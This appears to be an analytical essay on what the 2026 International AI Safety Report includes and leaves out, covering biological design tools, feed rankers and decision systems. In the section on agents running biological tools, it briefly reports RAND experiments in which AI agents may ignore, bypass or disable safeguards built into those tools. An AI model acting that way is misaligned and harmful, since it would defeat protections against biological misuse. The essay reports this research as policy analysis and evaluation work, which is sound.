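Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for this focus. The first is what they call the "evidence dilemma", which governments face when AI develops faster than research on its risks. Governments can act early and risk adopting policies that do not work, or wait for conclusive evidence and risk leaving people exposed to serious harm. They argue that this dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review is most useful there.

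The other reason is to complement work on the broader effects of AI, including that of the scientific panel the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

The tables of contents show what changed. The headings below are shortened.

| Category | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
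| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The interim report had covered the same thirteen subjects as the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, the writers removed six and added one, leaving eight. They kept all four subjects under malicious use but only one of the six under systemic risks, so the narrowing mainly reduced coverage of harms that come from wide use of AI across society.

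The six include market concentration and the global research divide, which Bengio and colleagues do not mention in their note on the change. One danger of market concentration is that many organisations depend on the same few AI systems, so one fault affects them all.

Some topics that lost their own section still appear in the text. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw includes concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews. The report now covers sexual images of people made without their consent, a serious invasion of privacy, under AI-generated content and crime.

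**Human autonomy**, the new subject, concerns people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust a system's output without checking it. They also discuss "AI companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of those users show signs of increased loneliness and spend less time with other people.

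The stated reasons do not fully explain this selection. An AI companion can probably make someone lonelier without using the most capable model, so it is debatable whether that risk arises at the frontier. Environmental effects could reasonably count as a frontier subject, because the largest models need enormous amounts of computation. In the 2025 edition, Bengio estimated that training a leading model took roughly ten billion times more compute than in 2010. A defender of the selection could answer that energy use depends on a model's size and how people run it, whereas emerging risks depend on what the model can do.

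The report does not consistently select risks for thin evidence either. Bengio and colleagues say there is now robust evidence for some of the risks they kept, such as harms from AI-generated media. The aim of complementing other work better explains why the report dropped bias and privacy, since the governments at Bletchley had listed fairness and privacy among the wider concerns about AI. How well that aim justifies dropping them depends on whether other bodies cover them, and the UN panel did not release even a preliminary report until five months after the 2026 edition.

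The narrowing seems to have shortened the review more than it deepened it. Another possible reason to cover fewer subjects is to give each more attention, but the average risk section is between six and seven pages in both editions. According to the contents pages, the 2025 edition has thirteen risk sections over about 87 pages, and the 2026 edition has eight over about 51. The section on loss of control shrank from about ten pages to eight. Page counts are only a rough measure because the layouts differ. Bengio said he wanted the new edition to be more accessible, and a shorter text may help with that.

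The change also brought the report closer to the British plan for the summit, which focused on misuse and loss of control and left bias to other bodies. The first two editions had gone well beyond that plan, and the 2026 edition still goes somewhat beyond it because it covers jobs and manipulation.

People were already arguing about this kind of focus in 2023. Weeks before the AI Safety Summit opened, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for the summit to go beyond frontier AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, defended the focus as understandable because frontier systems can behave in unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways, but argued that policymakers should not neglect the problems of traditional AI.

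That defence works better for the summit than for the 2026 edition. The summit lasted two days and had room for around 100 participants, so its organisers had to leave most subjects out. The report's writers had far longer and had already covered the subjects they dropped twice before. They could have updated those sections briefly, although each update would have taken up experts' time and left less space for the other subjects.

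### Objections to the word itself

The term "frontier AI" has critics too. Gina Helfrich objected to it in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024.

One problem with the word is that it sounds like praise. It suggests exploration and progress, and the UK government's glossary for the summit described frontier AI as "at the cutting edge of technological advancement" and therefore "offering the most opportunities". A company that calls its product a frontier model is advertising it as well as classifying it. The word may also suggest that people already understand the problems of older AI, which is not necessarily true.

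The meaning of "frontier" also varies. Anderljung and colleagues required a frontier model to be potentially dangerous, the British government required it only to be among the best, and the governments at Bletchley included some narrow AI in the term. So two people can agree that governments should study "frontier AI" while having different systems in mind.

The best defense of the term "frontier AI" is that researchers need some name for the most capable models, because new abilities often appear in them first. The governments at Bletchley considered those abilities poorly understood and hard to predict, and a different name would not change that concern. The report could instead say "the most capable general-purpose AI", a phrase its writers already use, and lose only the flattering associations of "frontier". It would still leave out narrow AI and lack the sections on bias and copyright.

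## Are biological design tools inside or outside the report?

A biological design tool is an AI model that learns from biological data and helps researchers design proteins, genomes or other biological material. Tools that can do many different biological tasks count as general-purpose AI, so they are within the International AI Safety Report's scope. Specialised tools are narrow AI, so they fall outside it. The 2026 edition still discusses both, partly because AI agents can now operate specialised tools for people who would struggle to use them alone.

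Biological design tools have clear benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how variants of the virus would fare and to speed up work on vaccines, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The worry is that someone could use similar abilities to make a pathogen more dangerous.

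### Two routes into the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues cover "AI-enabled biological and chemical tools" in their section on biological and chemical risks. These tools are models trained on biological or chemical data that can identify, categorise or design molecules and other biological or chemical entities. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for covering them.

First, some of the tools are general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues state that a *biological foundation model* falls within their definition because people can adapt it to a wide variety of scientific tasks within its field. The glossary also fits poorly with this, since it describes biological and chemical tools in general as "specialised".

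The interim report had reached the same conclusion in 2024. Bengio wrote there that models for proteins and other large molecules can predict how a protein folds, generate useful new proteins and do a range of related tasks, and that they "therefore fall under the definition".

The second reason is that general-purpose agents can now run more specialised tools, so less skilled people can use those tools by typing requests in ordinary language. The tool remains specialised, but the agent is general-purpose, so the two together are in scope even if the tool alone is not.

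This second route is much narrower than the first. A foundation model is in scope however people use it, but a specialised tool is in scope only when a general-purpose system is involved. If a trained biologist ran the same tool directly, any resulting harm would strictly be a harm from narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues don't apply the rule this strictly. They also describe experiments with "narrower" tools run without an agent, because these point to similar risks.

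### Where particular models fall

The table below classifies four models. Of these, the report names only AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose, so the other two classifications come from applying its definition.

| Model | What it does | Placement | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule | General-purpose | Very: all three editions list it |
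| Evo 2 | Predicts the effects of genetic changes and helps design genomes | General-purpose | Very: the 2026 edition lists it |
| AlphaProteo | Generates new protein designs | Probably narrow | Not very |
| A program that only predicts whether a molecule is toxic | Makes one kind of prediction | Narrow | Fairly: it depends on how developers built it |

AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind model, is the hardest of the four to classify. Bengio and colleagues mention it as a tool that can speed up research but do not say whether it is general-purpose. If it only designs proteins, it seems to perform one task or a few very similar ones. But Bengio counted generating new proteins among the abilities that made protein models general-purpose, and perhaps researchers could adapt AlphaProteo to other work. Google DeepMind gives access only to selected researchers, so most outsiders cannot test how adaptable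 it is.

Like the CV screener, the toxicity predictor would be in scope if developers had fine-tuned it from a general-purpose model, in this case a biological foundation model, even though the predictor itself looks like a clear example of narrow AI.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since about September 2024 and found that developers had fine-tuned 253 of them from an existing model. The most popular starting point was ESM-2, a protein language model, which was the basis for 58. The International AI Safety Report's table does not include ESM-2, but it would probably qualify as general-purpose because people have adapted it so often, for tasks such as predicting what a protein does or where other molecules bind to it. If so, dozens of apparently specialised tools are general-purpose under the adaptation rule.

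Not everyone classifies biological tools this way. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe the whole group as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That description is natural in comparison with a chatbot, but a reader who applied it to the International AI Safety Report would wrongly conclude that AlphaFold 3 was out of scope.

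### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

The phrase "biological design tools" comes from Jonas Sandbrink's 2023 paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher then at Oxford, argued that large language models mainly lower the barriers to biological misuse, while design tools mainly increase the maximum harm it could cause.

Lowering the barriers means more people can do what only a few could do before. A language model can explain specialist material to a beginner, point out problems the beginner had not thought to ask about, and help when an experiment goes wrong. Sandbrink noted that past weapons programmes often failed because they lacked this kind of expertise. He expected written advice to help much less with physical laboratory skills, such as handling a pipette.

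Raising the ceiling means the most capable groups can do things nobody could do before. Sandbrink thought design tools might eventually help someone create a pathogen worse than any found in nature. He also thought the tools might make biological weapons more attractive to governments, which have tended to find them too unpredictable. He considered terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, because few people want to do it and the design work would still take a lot of skill, time and money.

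Language models alone would spread existing capabilities to more people, while design tools alone would give skilled groups new ones. Sandbrink worried most that the two together could bring new capabilities to more people. He suggested that language models might provide an easy interface to design tools, help turn designs into physical organisms, or eventually become better at biological design than the specialised tools.

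In 2023, he described these risks as "still largely speculative". Researchers have since gathered more evidence about language models. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent study in which systems without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone did with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they had small samples and tested older models. Specialists still distinguish design tools from language models. Zakaria (2026), a RAND Europe researcher, calls design tools "a different threat surface to LLMs" in the presentation *Global Risk Index*.

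Sandbrink sorted models by what they learn from and what they help people make, whereas the report limits its scope by how many different tasks a model can do. Evo 2 is therefore both a biological design tool and general-purpose AI. The report covers essentially all of the language models that might make biological misuse easier, but only some of the design tools that might increase the worst harm it could cause.

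### The virus that infects bacteria

The most striking evidence about the ceiling involves a biological foundation model, which is in scope. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used the model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. They describe this as the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome, an organism's complete set of genetic instructions.

The virus infects bacteria, not people, so the experiment is good evidence that AI can help design a working virus but weak evidence that it can design one that would cause human disease. AI-generated designs often don't work as intended, so researchers still have to test them in a laboratory. That makes the models less useful to someone without one, although testing a batch of AI designs is much faster than producing designs by hand.

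Some developers try to keep their models from learning dangerous biology. Evo 2's developers left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of its training data, and the downloadable version of ESM3, another biological foundation model, has similar exclusions. Epoch AI cautions that further training can undo this protection once a model's weights are public.

Some evidence also concerns narrower tools. In one early demonstration that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. Laws and treaties make it hard to test whether a harmful design made by AI works, so most of this evidence concerns designs on a computer.

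### What surveys of the tools have found

An analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* identified 1,107 biological tools in 76 countries, and found that developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The main attempt to rate the risks of AI biological tools is the Global Risk Index, which Toby Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025. They assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning of high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case.

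Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These percentages match 13 out of 57 tools and eight out of 13. The second percentage is based on so few tools that reclassifying one would change it by almost eight percentage points.

The 57 tools were among the best available, so the result does not mean that 23% of all biological tools are dangerous. The ratings are judgements about what someone could do with a tool, not records of actual misuse. The 61.5% figure is also a little circular. Bengio and colleagues say the high ratings reflected how accessible a tool was as well as its capabilities, so one would expect many of the worst-rated tools to be open.

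Bengio and colleagues report that a different survey found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11. The data probably came from an earlier Epoch AI project, since *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes a collection of more than 360 biological models.

Epoch AI's newer survey is more than three times as large. Its researchers searched academic databases, which returned roughly 34,000 results, and used language models to pick out the relevant papers and extract information. They reviewed by hand 72 prominent models and every model that appeared to have safeguards.

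The overall share of models with safeguards barely changed, at 3.2%. Epoch AI's survey included leading general chatbot models, and 95% of those had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all the other models. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for only 2.5% of the models surveyed, and most of those were also leading chatbot models.

These numbers have limits of their own:

- The survey counts only safeguards that developers documented. Because the hand checks covered models that seemed to have safeguards, they would catch false reports more easily than omissions.
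- Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards work.
- The researchers know little about the models that drug and biotechnology companies keep to themselves.
- The 1.4% covers everything except the leading chatbot models, so it includes general-purpose models such as Evo 2. It is not a figure for narrow AI.

Many of these tools probably need no safeguards, which also makes a low percentage less alarming. About half of the models in the survey design proteins or small molecules, which is mostly ordinary drug research. The number of the 13 Red tools that have safeguards would be more useful, but the published percentages do not show it.

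### When an agent runs the tool

Biological tools have traditionally been hard to use. A user has to choose the right one, format the data correctly, often write some code, and interpret technical results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group formed by leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents could do much of this work for people who lack the training.

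The Forum cites a June 2026 study by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND, which found that agents based on language models can already perform initial tasks in selecting and operating several biological tools. Performing these tasks is still some way short of completing a whole project. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little research on how much chat interfaces improve access to these tools, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear.

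An agent and a tool may also be more dangerous together than separate tests would suggest. A developer might find that its chatbot cannot design a protein, and a university might find that its protein tool is too difficult for amateurs. Both could be right, but their findings would no longer be reassuring once the chatbot could run the tool. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to test the two together.

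Experiments by Casey Barkan and colleagues at RAND in July 2026 suggest that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. If this holds up, developers would also need protections in the agent and in the software that connects it to the tool. The Frontier Model Forum calls its analysis preliminary. The analysis drew on conversations with experts, including some at the Forum's member companies, and much of the brief is about what agents may be able to do in future.

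This research supports the decision to discuss specialised tools in a report on general-purpose AI. An agent could help cause more or less biological harm depending partly on the tools it can operate, so assessing it properly requires knowing something about those tools.

### Does the limit hide a risk?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards for specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose systems. Existing safeguards include leaving pathogen data out of training, restricting access, training models to refuse some requests, and marking outputs to make them traceable. Researchers have not thoroughly tested many of these, and users can remove some from open-weight models.

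One reason for the lag is that universities produce most biological models, while a handful of companies develop the leading language models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that the developers of biological tools are numerous and spread across many jurisdictions, which makes self-regulation less likely to succeed. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper, adds that academics face pressure to publish quickly and that model developers often lack biosecurity expertise. It concludes that voluntary risk assessment will not be enough.

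A critic could argue that the general-purpose limit makes this worse by drawing attention away from the tools with the weakest protection. The 2026 edition offers some support for that view. Its section on biological and chemical risks has a box on how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their models and a chart of how leading general-purpose systems perform on relevant tests, but nothing as detailed on the developers of specialised tools.

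But this imbalance might exist even without the limit. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that researchers have done significantly more work on biological risks from general-purpose AI, and that some basic measurements of biological models are still missing. The report reviews published evidence, so it could not include those measurements even if its scope were wider. Despite the limit, the 2026 edition does cover biological tools, including the misuse ratings, the 3% figure and the statement that safeguards lag.

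The more serious gap concerns skilled users. Specialised tools enter the report's scope because agents make them easier for less skilled people to use. But if Sandbrink was right, design tools matter most when skilled people use them, and they may not need an agent. A skilled person who runs a single-purpose tool directly is using only narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues say that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps skilled attackers or beginners, so it is too early to treat skilled users as less important.

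The International AI Safety Report partly closes this gap by discussing narrower tools anyway, but another team could apply the same definition strictly and leave those tools out.

Some protections do not depend on how anyone classifies the AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer used a chatbot, a foundation model or no AI at all. Sandbrink considered mandatory screening one of the most effective measures, but warned that AI could produce designs unlike any known threat. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software can now catch some AI-altered sequences and will need continual updating.

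### A separate threshold in the United States

The US government took a different approach in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). It also named biological threats as a focus for testing AI models.

A separate threshold makes sense because biological models are comparatively small. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for biology-specific models use about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading general models, so a single threshold high enough to cover only the leading chatbot models would exclude every biological model.

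The order's test did not depend on how many tasks a model could do, so a single-purpose model could meet it if developers trained it on enough sequence data with enough compute. The International AI Safety Report would class the same model as narrow. However, a model trained mainly on molecular structures or chemical data might not have met the order's condition about sequence data.

Compute may also be a poor measure of biological risk. GovAI calls this an open question and warns that compute thresholds may not identify the high-risk tools. According to Epoch AI, progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and this may be even more true of the abilities someone could misuse. Estimates of training compute exist for only a small share of the models in its survey, so a regulator would often have trouble telling whether a model exceeded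 a threshold.

The US government has since rescinded the order but remains concerned about biological risks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens".

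## What is left out along with recommender systems?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a user sees, such as posts, videos, products or advertisements. Most systems that rank social media feeds are narrow AI under the International AI Safety Report's definition, and no edition has a risk section about them. Researchers have found that these systems strongly affect what people see, but the evidence that they change what people believe is mixed. Their classification as narrow AI is becoming less certain because some platforms now rank posts with technology from language models.

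### How a feed ranker works

Early social media feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, with the newest at the top. Most large platforms now rank posts instead, usually in four steps:

1. The system gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows, and often from strangers' accounts too.
2. A model predicts how likely the person is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. The model learned to do this from records of how people reacted to earlier posts.
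3. The system multiplies each probability by a *weight*, a number that reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results to give each post a score.
4. The system sorts the posts by score and puts the highest at the top.

With three reactions, the formula is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a hide × chance of a hide)

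For example, suppose the model makes these predictions for one user:

| Post | Like | Reply | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| A local news story | 10% | 4% | 1% |

The order of the feed then depends on the weights:

| Weights | Photo | Insult | News | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1, hide 0 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | Photo |
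| Like 1, reply 5, hide 0 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.30 | Insult |
| Like 1, reply 5, hide −10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Photo |

The insult moves from second place to first and then to last, although the model's predictions never change. A company can therefore change what its feed promotes without training a new model. For the same reason, someone who knows what kind of model a platform uses can tell fairly little about which posts will do well there.

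Many platforms give a lot of weight to *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies and similar activity. This is an imperfect measure of what people want, since they also reply to posts that annoy them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that ranking by engagement on Twitter, now X, amplified divisive posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

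### Why ranking counts as narrow AI

In the 2026 edition's glossary, Bengio and colleagues give "ranking Web search results" as an example of narrow AI. The entry does not mention social media, but a feed ranker does a similar job. The main difference is that a feed ranker has no search query to start from, so it has to infer what the person wants. It may predict a dozen different reactions, but most people would probably consider those predictions very similar tasks.

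Specialised biological tools are also narrow, but the report covers them when an AI agent runs them for someone who could not do so alone. It doesn't cover feed rankers on this basis, because they already reach everyone who opens the app.

### Turning the algorithm off at Meta

Some of the best evidence on feeds comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta on its platforms Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. According to the researchers' announcement, carried in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, Meta paid for the research but could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

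In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users from the normal ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, and these users spent much less time on the platforms. Participants were unusually heavy users to begin with. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, compared with 37% more for those given the chronological feed.

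The content also changed. On Facebook, political content rose by about 15%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 69% from a starting share of only 2.6% of the feed. Uncivil posts fell by 43%.

Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in disagreement over issues, or in *affective polarisation*, which is hostility toward the opposing party. The experiment was large enough to detect quite small changes in affective polarisation, of about 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

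Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, removing reshared posts cut the amount of political news in people's feeds by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their attitudes did not change significantly. The other experiment reduced content from politically like-minded sources, which normally made up about half of what the median user saw. This had no measurable effect on affective polarisation or belief in false claims.

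These results are good evidence that changing an adult's Facebook feed for a few months has little effect on their political attitudes, but weaker evidence that feeds have no political effect at all. Each experiment changed the participants' feeds while most of their friends and relatives kept the normal algorithm. If ranking changes how a whole society talks about politics, participants would still have felt the effects through other people.

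The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the change might not have lasted long enough, that the platforms had been around for a long time, or that people had other sources of information. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, criticised Meta for presenting the findings as evidence that social media does little to cause harmful polarisation. He pointed out that the outside academics could not see users' raw data and had to trust Meta to supply it faithfully.

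### Turning the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiments tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed, but not what happens when they start using one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They were able to do this without X's cooperation because X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters of participants had already been using the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

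The table below gives the average effects of the switch in standard deviations. A positive number for a political attitude means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
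| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. About 25% of the people who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

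Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts that some participants saw, or would have seen, in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

The researchers think switching the ranked feed on and switching it off have different effects because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they later returned to the chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts, because that feed shows everyone they follow. If this explanation is right, turning the algorithm off does not undo its earlier influence.

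This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The result for switching the ranked feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. For instance, people who like to control what they see might also react more strongly to posts they did not choose. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still matter.

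The study has other limits. For most participants, it relied on self-reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The political effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. The results apply to one platform at one time, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

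A third approach is to keep the ranked feed and move only certain posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a week-long experiment on X that did this. Participants installed a browser extension that identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and moved those posts up or down in their feeds as they browsed.

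The researchers planned their analysis in advance and measured participants' emotions as well as affective polarisation. Changing the ranking altered how participants felt about the opposing party, which supports the hypothesis that feeds can polarise people by exposing them to polarising content.

The experiment is good evidence of what a ranker could do, but weaker evidence of what X's own ranker does, because the researchers chose which posts to move and in which direction. An experiment run through a browser extension also cannot show how people would react if everyone's feed changed at once.

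### Do the experiments conflict?

The findings from Meta and X conflict less than they first appear. Turning the algorithm off made no significant difference to political attitudes on either company's platforms. Only the X study tested turning it on, which changed users' views on policy and current events. Affective polarisation did not change in either study.

The results on affective polarisation are harder to reconcile, because it changed in the reranking experiment but not in the others. This may be because replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. The reranking experiment targeted hostile posts directly. But the experiments also differed in platform, year and method, so this explanation is only a guess.

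Studies in which people leave a platform also give some reason to think that social media matters. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook accounts reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. But leaving a platform removes everything on it, including friends' posts and advertisements, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

All these experiments studied Americans and concentrated on politics. They provide little evidence about whether rankers affect teenagers' mental health, what people buy, or politics in countries with many parties and few independent news sources. An experiment lasting a few weeks also can't measure the effects of using a ranked feed for ten years.

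### What the report covers instead

The 2026 edition has sections on manipulation and human autonomy, where a reader might expect to find recommender feeds. The manipulation section is mainly about AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues review experiments in which people changed their minds after reading AI-written text or talking to a chatbot, as well as real attempts to use AI for propaganda and fraud. The autonomy section covers reliance on AI tools, AI companions, and the quality of AI-generated information. The 2025 edition had a section on manipulation of public opinion but classed it as malicious use, a category that fits deliberate propaganda better than a company's ranking system promoting divisive posts by accident.

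Bengio and colleagues mention feeds briefly, in a list of gaps in the evidence on manipulation. They call for more research on "AI systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms", but they do not review the existing experiments on content distribution.

Three versions of the same event show where the gap lies:

- Someone uses a chatbot to write a misleading political post. The report covers the risk from the chatbot.
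- A narrow ranker then shows the post to a million people. The report does not assess the ranker's contribution.
- A person writes the same post without AI, and the ranker shows it to a million people. The whole event is outside the report.

The last version is probably much more common than the first. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

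The gap also affects risks that the report does cover. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, which may limit the damage from AI propaganda. But that cost depends partly on how feeds rank posts. A propagandist could reach a large audience for free on a feed that rewards angry replies, but almost no one on a feed that penalises posts people hide. The danger of cheap AI-written propaganda is therefore hard to estimate without knowing which kind of feed it will enter.

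There is a similar overlap with AI companions. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Developers often optimise feed rankers for engagement too. Evidence about feeds or companions could therefore help researchers decide what to look for in the other, though their effects may differ because only companions converse with users.

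A defender of the report could reply that feeds are an old technology and that the experiments have found only modest effects. Ranking posts by predicted likes does not require a frontier model, so the harms of feeds are hard to count as emerging risks. Others also have reasons to study feeds. EU law, for example, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services.

The age of the technology is a better reason to leave out recommender feeds than the weakness of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues treat limited evidence as a reason to cover a subject, and by that standard the conflicting research on feeds would be a reason to review them.

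### When a ranker uses a language model

Rankers were fairly easy to classify when each platform trained separate models to predict clicks and likes. Some platforms now rank with language models, or with large models trained for many recommendation tasks, so the result of the report's test depends on how engineers build the ranker.

The clearest case is a company fine-tuning a general-purpose language model to rank posts. The ranker would count as general-purpose, like the CV screener built on a language model, even if it ranked posts exactly as the narrow model it replaced did.

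X is a less clear case. In January 2026, it published code for a feed ranker that adapts the network design of Grok-1, a general-purpose language model. The ranker uses a user's history of likes, replies and other activity to predict how they will react to each new post. The system then combines those predictions using weights, much as in the example above.

Whether the ranker counts as general-purpose depends on what X took from Grok-1. If its engineers fine-tuned the trained model on users' activity, the ranker would be general-purpose under the adaptation rule. If they reused only the design and trained a new network, the ranker would inherit none of what Grok-1 had learned. It would have to qualify as general-purpose through its own tasks, and predicting likes, replies and blocks is probably too narrow a set. X describes adapting the code, which suggests that it reused only the design.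 If so, the ranker is narrow AI, even though it shares a design with a chatbot's model.

The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Gauthier and colleagues measured X's feed in 2023, so their results may not apply to a feed that uses the newer ranking model.

Large models trained for many recommendation tasks are even harder to classify. Suppose a company trains one model to rank posts, suggest friends, choose advertisements and decide when to send notifications. These could count as four tasks, since they involve different items and serve different purposes, or as one task, predicting how a person will respond to something on a screen. The report counts protein tasks separately, which gives the first view some support, but four parts of one app may not qualify as the "different contexts" in the 2026 edition's scope statement.

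Platforms can also combine general-purpose and narrow AI. A language model might label each post's topic or tone, and a small narrow model might use those labels to predict likes. This design is as hard to classify as the CV screener that combines two models.

Someone scrolling through a feed usually couldn't tell these designs apart. If a company replaced a narrow ranker with a fine-tuned language model, the feed would come within the report's scope, even though the posts users see might not change. The new ranker could also be more influential, for example if it used the meaning of posts and not just who had liked them. Even then, the frontier limit might keep it out of the 2026 edition if the language model were modest.

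## What is left out along with hiring, welfare, driving and weapons systems?

Decision systems score, sort or make decisions about people or actions, such as who gets a job interview or when a car brakes. Many are narrow AI, so the International AI Safety Report does not assess the harm they do, but the 2025 edition used evidence about them in its section on bias. Some hiring software now runs on language models and so counts as general-purpose AI, but the 2026 edition has no section on bias.

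### What the 2025 edition does with its own list

In the introduction to the 2025 edition, Bengio's list of harms that narrow AI can lead to includes biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical treatment recommendations, but not welfare. He adds that armed forces also use narrow AI, for instance in lethal autonomous weapons. He leaves all the topics he raises to unnamed "other fora".

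None of the four has a section of its own, but hiring and medicine come up in the section on bias, because researchers have found similar faults in general-purpose AI. The section on reliability mentions chatbots that give inaccurate medical information. Crashes and weapons systems do not come up in this way, because no risk section deals with driving or warfare.

### A health score that predicted costs

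Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to score patients and pick out those who need the most help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

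The software took a year of a patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the decision depended partly on the patient's doctor.

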